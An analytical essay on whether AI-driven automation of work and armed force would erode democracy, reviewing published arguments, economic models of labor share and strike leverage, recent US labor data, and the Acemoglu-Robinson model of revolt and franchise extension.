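# Whether AI's Concentration of Economic and Military Power Would Erode Democracy

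## The argument and what it assumes

Democracy on a national scale is recent. States first appeared about five thousand years ago, and kings, priests or other small groups have ruled them for nearly all of that time. Elections in which most adults can vote became common only in the past two centuries. Factories, mass taxation and mass armies spread over the same period, and many scholars have looked for a connection. According to one well-known account, rulers and owners came to need ordinary people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which allowed those people to bargain for political rights.

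Artificial intelligence (AI) could undo that bargain. Since the mid-2010s, several writers have argued that if machines did the work, produced the taxable income and fought the wars, power would pass to whoever controls the machines, perhaps while elections carried on as before. A reader can accept some parts of this argument and reject others.

Democracy here means a system in which most adults can vote, officials count the votes fairly and equally, and the winners govern. This definition includes present-day Norway but excludes ancient Athens, where women and slaves could not vote. Elites, such as the owners of the largest companies, are the minority who control a society's main productive assets, its armed force or its government. Leverage is the ability to make those in power worse off by withdrawing work, taxes, service or obedience, or by revolting. Dockworkers use it when they close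 a port. Formal power is political power that law and institutions assign, such as a citizen's vote. Actual power rests on wealth, weapons or the ability to organize, so a general whose tanks surround parliament has a great deal of it even if the constitution gives him no formal power.

### The premises

The argument rests on four claims:

1. AI makes most people's work unnecessary.
2. AI makes most people unnecessary to armed force, which includes police and surveillance as well as armies.
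3. Political power follows economic and military importance.
4. Formal rights do not last once that importance is gone.

Taxes belong with premise 1, because people who earn nothing pay little tax. Premises 1 and 2 are forecasts about technology. Premise 3 is a generalization about history, and premise 4 extends it to a case nobody has observed: a rich, working democracy that no longer needs its citizens for production or defense. Premise 4 could be false even if premise 3 explains the past well. A government may have granted the vote because it needed factory workers, while later governments keep it for other reasons, such as courts, habit, or each party's expectation of winning the next election.

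Two further assumptions usually go unstated. One is that only a few people control the machines. If most households owned a share of them and had a say in how they ran, people would still matter as owners even if their work was no longer needed. The other is that those in control want something that voters would refuse them. Without such a conflict, they would have little motive to take power from anyone.

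### Three conclusions

Writers on the subject tend to run together three different outcomes, and each outcome needs a different set of premises.

The most modest conclusion is that democracy would no longer arise where it does not already exist. A dictator who does not need protesters' work, or their sons as soldiers, has little reason to offer them elections. This conclusion requires premises 1, 2 and 3 but not premise 4, since the people concerned have no formal rights to lose. It could be true even if every present democracy survived.

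Democratic breakdown is the end of free elections, whether through a coup or because an elected government dismantles them. It requires the strong form of premise 4, in which somebody actually abolishes the rights. Premise 2 matters most, because ending elections against the public's will requires people willing to enforce the decision, and obedient machines could replace them. Premise 1 would make breakdown easier, since a general strike would no longer do damage, but a coup with a robotic army could succeed even in a country where everybody still had a job.

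The evidence on ordinary, pre-automation democratic breakdowns is mixed. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, a literature review on automation and democracy, cites a finding that only a fifth of democracies avoided breakdown once a slide toward autocracy had begun. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, reports nearly the opposite, that democracies have survived backsliding more often than they have broken down after it. The two findings probably rest on different definitions of when a slide begins. The optimistic finding is also conditional, since it holds that old democracies are unlikely to turn into autocracies "absent permissive material conditions". According to premises 1 and 2, AI would change material conditions, so the finding is less reassuring about AI than about present politics.

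Hollowing out is the loss of voters' influence over policy while elections continue. It needs premises 1 and 3 and a weaker form of premise 4, in which rights remain in law but lose their effect. It does not need premise 2, because it requires no action by soldiers, human or mechanical. It is also the hardest of these outcomes to detect. Anyone can check whether an election took place, but political scientists can dispute for decades whether its result changed policy. Evidence that established democracies rarely collapse is therefore not evidence against hollowing out.

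### How the argument developed

Lee Drutman, a fellow at the think tank New America, and Yascha Mounk, then a lecturer on government at Harvard, gave an early full version of the argument in *When the Robots Rise*, published in The National Interest in 2016. They borrowed from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson the idea that elites compare what they would lose by tolerating democracy with what they would lose by suppressing it. In their view, automation gives elites more reason to suppress democracy and makes it easier to do so. As wages fall and the middle class shrinks, more voters want redistribution and the rich have more to lose from it. Drones and surveillance software make repression cheaper and remove the worry about whether the army will stay loyal, and social unrest does less damage to the incomes of people whose businesses run without staff. As a result, they argue,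 most people become dispensable to the rich "for the first time in human history".

Drutman and Mounk expect elites either to co-opt the democratic process or to abandon it. The essay does not say what would determine whether democracy is hollowed out or breaks down. They propose enough redistribution to preserve a middle class, but recognize that this gives the rich their reason to turn against democracy, and that the rich will fight redistribution harder the more unequal society is. So it has to come early, while voters can still get it passed.

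In *Is democracy a fad?*, an essay first posted on his blog, Garfinkel (2021) extended the time scale from decades to centuries. He first asks why democracy spread when it did. On the account he favors, industrialization made democracy easier for elites to accept. A car factory is harder to confiscate and divide up than an estate, its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad, and the schools that voters ask for also give the owner better workers. Industrialization also made democracy harder to refuse, because it brought people into cities, where crowds form easily, and into mass armies, and it created long supply chains that unrest could disrupt.

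Full automation would reverse most of this. Strikes and draft resistance would lose their force, and so would revolt if machines could suppress protest better than police do. Elites would also have more to fear from voters, many of whom would live on welfare payments, and nobody could claim that differences in wealth reflected hard work. Garfinkel describes the present as a "valley" between industrialization and widespread automation, with conditions that happen to suit democracy. The image concerns whether democracy can grow. Predicting that existing democracies will disappear also requires premise 4, for which the essay offers little support. The essay also gives two reasons they might survive. In an enormously rich economy, elites might not much mind sharing, because the difference between owning everything and owning half of it would matter less to them. Automated vote counting and law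 enforcement might also lock democratic institutions in place, though Garfinkel adds that a dictator could use the same tools to lock in a dictatorship.

Those essays have elites making a choice, whereas Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a gradual loss of human influence without such a choice. They distinguish two ways in which people keep large institutions working in their favor. People do so explicitly, through voting and consumer choice, and implicitly, because economies and governments cannot run without human labor and thought. They suspect that the implicit kind matters more for states, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen it missing. That last point is fair, but it also means that nobody has direct evidence of what happens without it.

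In discussing governments, Kulveit and colleagues consider taxes, security forces and law. Including law extends the argument beyond workers and soldiers to the officials, judges and police a state depends on to interpret rules, who sometimes decline to apply them. A government that handed these jobs to AI would lose that check even if its army stayed human. Before anything resembling a coup, they expect democratic procedures to continue formally but gradually lose meaning, as politicians rely on AI systems for advice on what to legislate, how to draft it, and what the law already is.

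Kulveit and colleagues also reject the remedy that Drutman and Mounk proposed. They argue that if citizens live on state payments funded by taxes on AI companies, the link between taxation and representation is broken and the government gains economic leverage over voters. Redistribution would then only move the problem from the economy to the state. The strength of this objection depends on premise 4. Pensioners in democracies also live on state payments, and they vote in large numbers to protect them. If the vote keeps its force even when voters lack economic power, dependence on the state is much less dangerous than Kulveit and colleagues suppose. Their final worry is that humanity as a whole could lose control of its institutions and perhaps die out, which goes well beyond democracy and would need separate premises.

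Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply similar reasoning to both companies and states. They write that these powerful actors care about ordinary people because people bring in money, as taxes or profits, and because people affect who stays in power, by voting or threatening revolt. AI that replaces labor removes the first reason. They compare the result with states that live on oil revenue and neglect their citizens. In their account, however, votes still matter after automation, so it remains open whether the second reason would be enough on its own.

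They do not treat the outcome as settled. They think incentives shape societies strongly over the long run, but that cultures and institutions change slowly. Norway, for example, had a stable democracy before it found oil, and has shared the proceeds widely. Their remedies mostly target premise 1 and the unstated assumption that control will be concentrated. They propose building AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and later giving everyone control of their own AI systems. They would also strengthen democratic institutions directly, which makes sense only if premise 4 can be made false.

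Von Knebel sorts the academic literature into explanations of why democracy arose and explanations of why it has lasted. The explanations for its rise are economic growth with falling inequality, the need for willing soldiers, and the value of educated workers. The explanations for its survival are faster growth and innovation, success in war, and better decisions thanks to a freer flow of information. These describe a contest between states in which democracies did better than autocracies, a mechanism that the earlier essays barely mention. Soviet central planners could not process enough information to run an economy well. If AI let an autocracy do so, and innovate without free inventors, democracies would lose their advantage even if no elite at home wished them harm.

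The review has weaknesses, some of which von Knebel concedes. Modern democracy is young, so samples are small and rival explanations are hard to rule out, and studies disagree on whether democracies innovate more. Von Knebel also doubts that fear of overthrow drove elites to extend the vote, largely because heavily armed populations are no more likely to live in democracies, but that is thin evidence about strikes and unarmed crowds. A more serious problem is that the review mostly leaves out a country's past experience of political pluralism and the presence of democratic neighbors, on the grounds that they are less central and harder to influence. Automation would not obviously weaken either factor, so omitting them is likely to make democracy look more exposed to AI than it is.

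### Whether anyone has to intend it

In Drutman and Mounk's account, elites "rebel against democracy" because it has become too expensive for them. Garfinkel likewise imagines people at the top deciding how much to concede, and says his analysis assumes that humans still make the political decisions. Drago and Laine's argument depends less on ill will. An executive may be fond of the junior staff and replace them anyway, because a competitor who did so first would drive the firm out of business, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires no scheme by any human or machine, and in it even the politicians who appear to be in charge lose control of decisions.

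The disagreement over intent affects which safeguards could work. If someone has to decide to end or bypass democracy, that person's loyalties, rivals and fear of prison stand in the way, and journalists and courts have a culprit to look for. If competition alone is enough, democracy could erode even under well-meaning elites. Competition gives firms or states a reason to ignore voters who slow them down, but it is much less clear why it would give anyone a reason to cancel an election. The arguments that don't require intent therefore support hollowing out better than they support breakdown, which someone usually brings about deliberately.

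### The argument from democracy's rarity

Part of Garfinkel's pessimism comes from history and doesn't depend on AI. Dictatorship was the normal form of state for about five thousand years. Democracy has been common for only about two hundred, and other trends that lasted about that long have reversed. For example, some small Greek states came close to full democracy for a couple of centuries and then lost it. European witch-hunting grew rapidly from the early sixteenth century and had nearly vanished by the early eighteenth.

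From this, Garfinkel estimated the chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies a thousand years from now than today, assuming that at least a million people exist then and still largely govern themselves. He first put it at 80 percent, then lowered it to 65 percent after some reflection and comments from readers, and called the new figure "mostly made-up". He explains that the estimate rests more on the rarity of democracy than on automation, so quoting it as the probability that AI will end democracy would be a mistake.

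A crude calculation suggests how much can be inferred from a 200-year trend. Suppose someone knows only how long the trend has run and treats the present as a random moment in its life. The chance that it lasts at least another 1,000 years is then 200 divided by 1,200, or one in six, and the chance that it lasts at least another 30 years is 200 divided by 230, or about 87 percent. This reasoning gives some reason to doubt that the trend will last another millennium, but little reason to expect it to end in the next few decades.

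Many long trends have also lasted. Christianity and Islam have kept spreading for well over a thousand years, and the rise of states has never reversed; Garfinkel mentions these cases. Without a count, the claim that centuries-long trends "often" reverse could describe 5% of them or 90%. One could also argue that the past two centuries brought far more economic and technical change than earlier ones, so surviving them is stronger evidence that a political system can last. Garfinkel replies that the coming centuries may change just as fast, and thinks the two points roughly cancel out.

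The argument from rarity depends most on the choice of comparison group. Democracy is rare among all states in history but common among rich industrial states. An influential view in anthropology holds that hunter-gatherer bands mostly made decisions by consensus. If that is right and these bands are counted too, autocracy occupies only the last stretch of the human past. Other researchers now think that many of these societies were larger and more unequal than that view suggests. Picking the right group requires a theory of what made democracy possible, so the argument from rarity cannot replace premise 3.

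The long record does show that premise 3 needs tightening. For most of those five thousand years, kings and priests depended on farmers' labor and grain yet conceded very little to them, so being necessary was not enough. On Garfinkel's account, industrial workers could also act together and hurt owners by stopping work. If that is right, political power depends more on leverage than on being needed, and people could lose their leverage well before machines do all the work. They would lose it once owners could keep their plants running through a strike.

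## How AI could shift income and bargaining power from workers to owners

Owners can keep a plant running through a strike only if machines can do what the strikers did. Economists describe how far machines can do this with a production function, a formula that gives an economy's output from its labor and its capital, meaning machines, buildings and software. A standard version is:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

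Y is output, K is capital and L is labor. The number a sets the weight of capital in production, and r sets how easily capital and labor can replace each other. Economists usually measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r). If the elasticity is 2, firms respond to a 1 percent rise in the price of labor relative to capital by using about 2 percent more capital per worker. The elasticity is high in a warehouse where robots and people can carry the same boxes, and low in a trucking firm where every truck needs a driver, because buying more trucks only makes drivers scarcer.

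### Income and leverage in a simple economy

Suppose a is 0.4, labor stays at 1, capital grows from 1 to 100, and each input earns what its last unit adds to output, as it would in competitive markets. The labor share, the fraction of income paid for work rather than to owners of capital, starts at 60 percent.

| | At the start | 100 times the capital, elasticity 2 | 100 times the capital, elasticity 0.5 |
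| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output | 1 | 21.2 | 1.66 |
| Labor share | 60% | 13% | 99% |
| Wage | 0.60 | 2.76 | 1.64 |
| Owners' income | 0.40 | 18.4 | 0.01 |

With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and K^r rises from 1 to 10, so the labor share falls to 0.6 divided by 4.6, or about 13 percent. The wage still rises to about 4.6 times its original level, because output grows to 21 times its original level, which more than makes up for the smaller share. With an elasticity of 0.5, the labor share rises to about 99 percent. Capital is then so plentiful relative to the workers who run it that owners earn less in total from a hundred machines than they used to earn from one.

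Workers' bargaining power depends partly on how much output would fall if they all stopped working, which the labor share does not measure. Setting L to zero represents a total strike. With an elasticity of 2 and the original capital, it cuts output from 1 to 0.16, a loss of 84 percent. With 100 units of capital, it cuts output from 21.2 to 16, a loss of about 24 percent. Owners save the wages, so their own income falls by less: 60 percent in the first case and 13 percent in the second. Owners facing the smaller loss have less reason to negotiate and may prefer to wait. Workers in the second case therefore have far less bargaining power, even though they earn nearly five times as much before the strike. With an elasticity of 0.5, a total strike reduces output to zero no matter how many machines there are.

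In both strikes at the higher elasticity, output falls by more than the workers' share of income, because a wage reflects what one worker adds while everyone else is at work, whereas a strike removes everyone at once. The difference can be very large for a small group at a bottleneck. Suppose a port handles $50 million of cargo a day and relies on 30 pilots to bring in the ships. If each pilot earns $1,000 a day, their combined pay is 0.06 percent of the value of the cargo, but they can stop all of it. Their pay may be modest because many people could learn the job in a few years, but they have leverage in a strike because nobody can learn it in a few days.

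Such leverage has limits. When US air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981, President Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and controllers who had not joined the strike kept a reduced schedule of flights running. Owners also have the most reason to automate the jobs where a strike would hurt them most. And technicians who could shut down a country's data centers might use that power to raise their own pay without demanding anything for other citizens. The same amount of leverage probably does more for democracy when it is spread across millions of people than when a few hundred hold it.

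### If machines could do every job

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models the limiting case, an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI). Restrepo defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work, including physical work through machines, and he assumes that computing power keeps growing without limit.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as is likely true of energy production. He calls work supplementary if the economy can keep growing without more of it, as might be true of the arts or hospitality. In his model, machines eventually do all bottleneck work, alone or alongside people, because an economy that left any of it to a fixed number of humans would stop growing. Some supplementary work may remain exclusively human.

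If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run becomes A(Q + H), where Q is the stock of computing power, H is the computing power it would take to reproduce everything people do, and A converts computing into output. A worker earns what it would cost to replace them with computing, which stays above zero because computing remains scarce. But labor's share of income is H/(Q + H), which shrinks toward zero as Q grows. A total strike would reduce output by the same fraction. Restrepo writes that with AGI "we would not be missed," whereas today the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working.

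Supplementary work doesn't stop labor's share of income from falling. Its wages are also capped, because above a certain wage automating the work would be cheaper.

Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. He imagines a small group of workers who withdraw to a zone without AGI and produce as people did before. In an efficient market, their withdrawal can't raise total output, so they must already earn at least as much outside the zone as they would inside it. The result applies to total wages, so particular groups can still lose. If sudden advances in software drive the change, pay for a skill drops abruptly when machines take over the last task that required it.

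The proof also assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo concedes that it fails if the people in the zone must compete with the AGI economy for land or energy, though he expects AGI to make such resources more plentiful. This condition is very important to the political argument because people whose work nobody needs could support themselves in the old way only if those in power let them keep the land they would need.

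The limit also looks distant on the figures Restrepo cites. The world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second, by those figures, and a human brain 10^16 to 10^18. If replacing a worker took as much computing as a brain performs, those computers could replace between 1,000 and 100,000 people. The comparison is crude because the capacity estimate dates from 2023 and AI does many tasks with far less computing than a brain uses. But it gives some idea of how much computing may have to grow before labor's share approaches zero in the model.

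### Scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from an institute belonging to Anthropic, which sells AI, considers the nearer future. It divides the US economy into tasks. Machines and people can fully replace each other within a task, but one task is a poor substitute for another (the elasticity of substitution is 0.5).

In the simple economy above, the labor share rose with an elasticity of 0.5. It falls in all three of their scenarios because AI takes over tasks that people used to do, which corresponds to a rise in a in the simple formula. With capital and labor both at 1, raising a from 0.4 to 0.55 lowers the labor share from 60 to 45 percent whatever the elasticity. Treating AI only as an accumulation of machines therefore leaves out an important part of automation.

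| In 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks that AI performs or assists | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
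| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

Cognitive workers, who hold management, professional, sales and office jobs, make up about 62 percent of US employment. The scenarios also differ in how often AI replaces workers instead of assisting them, and in how many new tasks appear for people. In the extreme scenario, AI works alone in 90 percent of its uses and creates no new tasks for people. Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

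In the extreme scenario, almost all of the gain goes to owners, with capital income 81 percent higher than it would have been without AI and total labor income only 0.5 percent higher. Wages depend heavily on how quickly owners can add capital. If the supply of capital responds weakly, the average wage ends up 9 percent below its path without AI, and if it responds without limit, 30 percent above. Either way, labor's share of income falls to between 41 and 49 percent.

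Korinek and colleagues don't estimate what a strike would cost, but their assumptions imply that a general strike would stop production unless machines could take over the remaining human tasks at short notice. People still do most tasks even in the extreme scenario, and with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, the economy can't produce anything if those tasks aren't done. In that scenario, labor would have lost a quarter of its share of income but kept most of its collective leverage.

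But that leverage would move from one group of workers to another. Striking accountants would compete with software and with many unemployed accountants, while electricians would be scarcer than ever. This shift depends on Korinek and colleagues leaving out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030.

### The evidence to late 2026

The official US labor share was 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to preliminary data in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) puts the peak at 66.2 percent, in late 1960. The series covers businesses outside farming, which produce about three quarters of GDP, so it isn't directly comparable with the 60 percent that Korinek and colleagues start from.

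Small movements in the series deserve little weight because the figures can be revised. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* reported 52.9 percent for the second quarter, which is lower than the later "record" low, so the September revision of the national accounts must have raised the earlier figure.

The causes of the long decline are disputed. Daily Sabah lists weaker unions, the move of manufacturing abroad, automation and possibly AI. Raymond Robertson, an economist at Texas A&M University, stresses automation, according to UA.News' *Labor's share of US output falls to record 52.8%*. The timing counts against AI as the main cause, because most of the fall came before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The economist Ray Perryman notes in Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* that labor's share was still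 above 64 percent in 2001 and dropped after the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009. It has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010.

Perryman also points to a sharp drop since the beginning of 2025, which fits AI better. However, part of the income that workers don't receive is not profit. He cites an estimate that replacing worn-out equipment takes nearly 17 cents of every dollar of gross income, and taxes take about another 10. Computers and software wear out quickly, so a boom in data centers can lower the labor share even if no worker loses a job. Excluding equipment replacement and taxes, profits, interest and rents have still risen from about 17 percent of net income in 2000 to 22.6 percent, though this gain for owners is smaller than the headline series might suggest.

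If weaker unions explain much of the fall in the labor share, workers lost bargaining power even though firms needed their work as much as before, and the fall isn't evidence that machines can replace people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' other figures don't show unusually rapid replacement either. Output per hour has grown by 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, the same as its average since 1947, and total hours worked were slightly higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Over that year, real hourly pay rose 1.0 percent and output per hour rose 2.1 percent. This mildly resembles the simple economy with an elasticity of 2, where pay rises and the labor share falls, but many other causes could produce the same pattern.

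The best-known sign of displacement concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used payroll records and found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13 percent since late 2022 relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar decline. Other changes also affected these occupations during this period, including higher interest rates and the technology industry's retreat from its pandemic hiring spree, and their effects are difficult to separate from AI's.

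In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked survey answers from about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official employment records. They found practically no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours, although many of the workers used them. Their data end in 2024, when the tools were much weaker. The result is compatible with a fall in the hiring of beginners, since a firm can hire fewer of them without dismissing anyone or cutting anyone's pay.

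Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects visible in economy-wide data as "relatively muted." They say this is consistent with either modest or extreme change later, because their scenarios barely differ until after 2027. Present employment figures therefore can't show whether AI will make most people's work unnecessary, though they are evidence that it hasn't done so yet.

### People as owners

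People could still matter as owners of the machines, but most own very little of them today. ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth*, an article by an advocate of wider ownership, reports that the richest tenth of US households hold about 90 percent of stocks and mutual funds, while the poorer half hold about 1 percent. Houses are more widely owned than stocks, but a house doesn't give its owner a claim on the profits from AI.

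Suppose everyone in the simple economy earns the same wage and the poorer half of the population owns 1 percent of the capital. At the start, that half receives about 30 percent of all income. After capital has grown a hundredfold with an elasticity of 2, it receives about 7 percent. Its members would still be about five times richer than before, but their spending would matter far less to sellers.

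Ownership also differs from control. Anyone with some savings can buy shares in Microsoft or the chip designer Nvidia. But at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes with a small minority of the shares, because his shares carry extra votes. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation received about 26 percent of the company and Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. A person with an index fund in a retirement account gets a little of such companies' profit and almost no say in what they do.

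Small shareholders also lack an equivalent of the strike. A strike takes labor away from the firm, whereas selling a share only passes it to someone else and doesn't interrupt production. To gain leverage from ownership, people would need to act together and hold enough votes to direct the company.

The ImpactAlpha article argues that universal payments and national wealth funds would not change who has control. It suggests that operators of driverless taxis pay part of their fare revenue, 15 percent in one version, into a trust governed by former drivers. The trust would pay the drivers an income and hold shares in the companies. This arrangement could give drivers a collective voice, but a government would have to be willing to make it a condition of the operating permit.

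### Whether AI profits would concentrate

The number of owners would depend partly on competition. Athey and Scott Morton's *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (2025) finds concentration at several stages of the AI industry. Nvidia dominates advanced chips, a few companies supply the large models that other firms build products on, and established firms control many of the operating systems and office programs through which AI reaches users.

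Athey and Scott Morton model a country that buys AI from a single foreign supplier. The supplier charges a fee for each use, which raises the price of whatever firms make with AI, and a fee for access, which keeps some new firms out of the market. If a regulator caps only one fee, the supplier makes up for it with the other. Displaced workers crowd into other jobs and push down wages there, while the supplier's profits leave the country. Athey and Scott Morton note that the model may also approximate a country that has its own AI firms, if those firms' profits don't circulate widely at home.

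Athey and Scott Morton show that higher AI prices can hurt workers, even if those prices slow their replacement by AI. If AI is already cheap enough to have replaced much of an industry's labor, a price increase can shrink the whole industry and reduce demand for the remaining workers, who were already hurt by AI's arrival.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) presents a more extreme scenario as a tail risk. Governments eager for growth and afraid of foreign rivals would give AI companies special legal treatment, and the companies would use their advantage to absorb other industries, such as energy and logistics. Such a company could punish a firm or an entire country by cutting off access to its AI. Carvalho says this outcome depends on how hard it is for competitors to catch up with the leading models. If catching up is cheap, competition would push prices down and pass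 much of the benefit to customers.

Competition would not restore workers' leverage. Markets in Restrepo's model are perfectly competitive, and almost all income still ends up with the owners of computing power. Fierce competition could even make workers replaceable sooner by making AI cheaper. Carvalho likewise argues that AI and robots could end capital and labor's dependence on each other whether or not the leading companies have secure monopolies. Competition would still have a political benefit, because a hundred rival owners would find it harder than three to agree on a common policy toward voters, and some of them might want voters as allies against the others.

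Even widespread ownership of AI might not last. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel revisit Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth inequality tends to keep growing unless something interrupts it. They think Piketty was probably wrong about the past, because capital needed labor. As owners accumulated machines, workers became scarcer relative to capital, and much of the gain went to wages. The simple economy with an elasticity of 0.5 is an extreme case, where owners' total income falls as their capital grows.

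If machines can replace workers, that limit on inequality no longer holds. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes and live on capital that returns 5 percent a year. If one saves all of its income and the other saves half, the first family's fortune will be about 11 times as large after a century, and the second will have no wages to help it catch up. Trammell and Patel conclude that preventing extreme inequality would take steeply progressive taxes on capital, with countries cooperating so that the capital can't move abroad to avoid them.

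Their conclusion holds only if rich families keep saving for generations and keep their fortunes together. Many of today's rich spend heavily, give money away or divide it among several heirs, and it is hard to know whether their descendants would do the same. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, has raised the more basic objection that the argument assumes human property rights would survive in a world where AI does all the work. Shares, like votes, are formal rights, and if machines both did the work and enforced the law, small shareholders would depend on whoever controlled those machines to keep honoring their rights.

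## Whether the threat of revolt and strikes won people the vote

Votes are worth having only if the people with actual power respect them. Yet during the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, parliaments elected by a small, rich minority repeatedly gave the vote to poorer people who might use it to tax the rich. One explanation is that the rich feared revolution more than taxes. Acemoglu and Robinson's 2006 book *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* turns this old idea into a mathematical model. Drutman and Mounk based their forecast about robots on the same reasoning.

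### When revolt pays

In the model, a rich elite rules a poorer majority. Suppose a country has 100 people and an income of 100. Ten people belong to the elite and receive half of the income, and the other 90 share the rest. If the 90 revolt, they take everything, but the fighting permanently reduces the country's income by 40. They end up with 60 to share instead of 50, so revolt pays. More generally, if s is the elite's share of income and m is the fraction of output that revolt destroys, citizens get 1 − m by revolting and 1 − s otherwise. Revolt therefore pays when:

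s > m

People may not revolt even when a revolt would leave them better off. A farmworker who stays at home gains as much from a new government as one who storms the barracks, so everyone would rather let others take the risk. Acemoglu and Robinson describe how movements get around this by persuading people that the cause is worth a sacrifice, paying those who take part, or reserving the confiscated land for those who fought. These methods rarely work for long, and they tend to work when a war, a bad harvest or a slump has made the government vulnerable. The rest of the theory depends on the threat of revolt being temporary.

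Acemoglu and Robinson assume that a revolt always succeeds if enough people join. That is hard to assume if machines can put down revolts, so it is worth extending their model with a probability of success, p. If a failed revolt leaves citizens with nothing, revolt pays when:

p(1 − m) > 1 − s

With s = 0.5, m = 0.4 and certain success (p = 1), citizens would get 0.6 by revolting and 0.5 otherwise, so they gain by revolting. Now suppose automation has raised the elite's share to 0.9 and cut the chance of success to 5 percent. Citizens have a much stronger motive, because a successful revolt would multiply their income by six instead of by 1.2. But their expected payoff from revolting is 0.05 × 0.6, or 0.03, which is less than the 0.1 they already have. They would gain by revolting only if the chance of success were above about 17 percent.

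At the original level of inequality, people would have needed a chance of success above 83 percent to revolt. Higher inequality by itself therefore makes people willing to revolt at much worse odds. Automation makes revolt less attractive only if it lowers the chance of success enough to outweigh the larger gain from winning.

These figures probably overstate the motive to revolt, because they are based only on shares of output. In the simple economy described earlier, wages rose to nearly five times their original level while labor's share collapsed. Comfortable people have more to lose from prison or death than hungry people do, and extra income matters less to them. Automation could also raise or lower m. Rebels who captured an automated factory might be able to run it without the old managers, or they might find that its owners had disabled the software from abroad.

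### Why a promise may not be enough

Elites who face a serious threat of revolt can repress it, pay people to stay home, or share power. In the example, citizens would gain only 10 by revolting while the elite would lose all 50, so the elite would rather pay citizens slightly more than 10. But once the harvest has recovered and the crowds have gone home, the elite has no reason to keep paying, and citizens know this when they consider the offer. Economists call this a commitment problem. A promise is hard to believe when the person making it will later have both the power and a reason to break it.

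Suppose voters would choose taxes that move 15 a year from the elite to everyone else. With the vote, citizens would have 65 a year, more than the 60 they could get by revolting. The elite could promise the same 15 without giving up power, but citizens would expect to receive it only in years when revolt threatened. If that happens one year in ten, and people value next year's income at 95 percent of this year's, the promise is worth only about 2 a year. Citizens who accepted it would have about 52, so they would do better to revolt. The vote solves this problem because it gives citizens formal power to keep the transfers going after their ability to revolt has faded.

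This works only if the vote is harder to take back than a promise. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that it is, partly because people build organizations around it. After the Second Reform Act widened the British electorate in 1867, the Conservatives and Liberals set up local clubs and networks of organizers to win over the new voters. Ending elections would have wasted that work, so the people who had done it had reason to defend elections, and their organizations made it easier to resist. That reason doesn't depend on anyone's value as a factory worker.

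The outcome also depends on how often there is a threat of revolt. The table applies Acemoglu and Robinson's formulas to the example. In every row, citizens would get 60 a year from revolt and 65 from the vote.

| Revolt threatens | Citizens' average income if the elite only promises | What the elite does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year in 10 | 52 | Represses |
| 1 year in 2 | 58 | Grants the vote if repression would cost it more than 57% of its income in a threatened year; otherwise represses |
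| 9 years in 10 | 64 | Pays citizens and keeps power if repression would cost it more than 22% of its income in a threatened year; otherwise represses |

If people can threaten revolt almost every year, the elite's promises are believable because people can soon punish a broken one, so the elite never needs to give up power. If threats are rarer, the promises are less believable, and only the vote will satisfy people. But the elite also has to make concessions less often, and it would make none if there were no threats at all.

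Repression is also more attractive to the elite when threats are rare, because the elite pays for it only in years with a threat, whereas voters would tax the elite every year. With a threat one year in ten, repression would be cheaper for the elite than democracy even if each act of repression cost a full year's income. But the model overstates the case for repression by assuming that it always works. In Romania in 1989, the army changed sides and joined the demonstrators.

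If AI made uprisings rarer but still possible, those that did occur might be harder to settle with money. People who doubted they would get another chance to revolt would insist on lasting power, and rulers would have more reason to use force.

Acemoglu and Robinson use the effect of frequent threats to explain why Germany, which had the best-organized workers' movement in nineteenth-century Europe, got a welfare state before full democracy, while Britain and France, where workers were less organized, extended political rights first. They argue that German workers could hold the elite to its promises, so the elite did not have to give up power. The example fits only partly, because all adult German men could vote for the national parliament from 1871, decades before all British men could vote for theirs. But the German parliament could not choose or dismiss the government.

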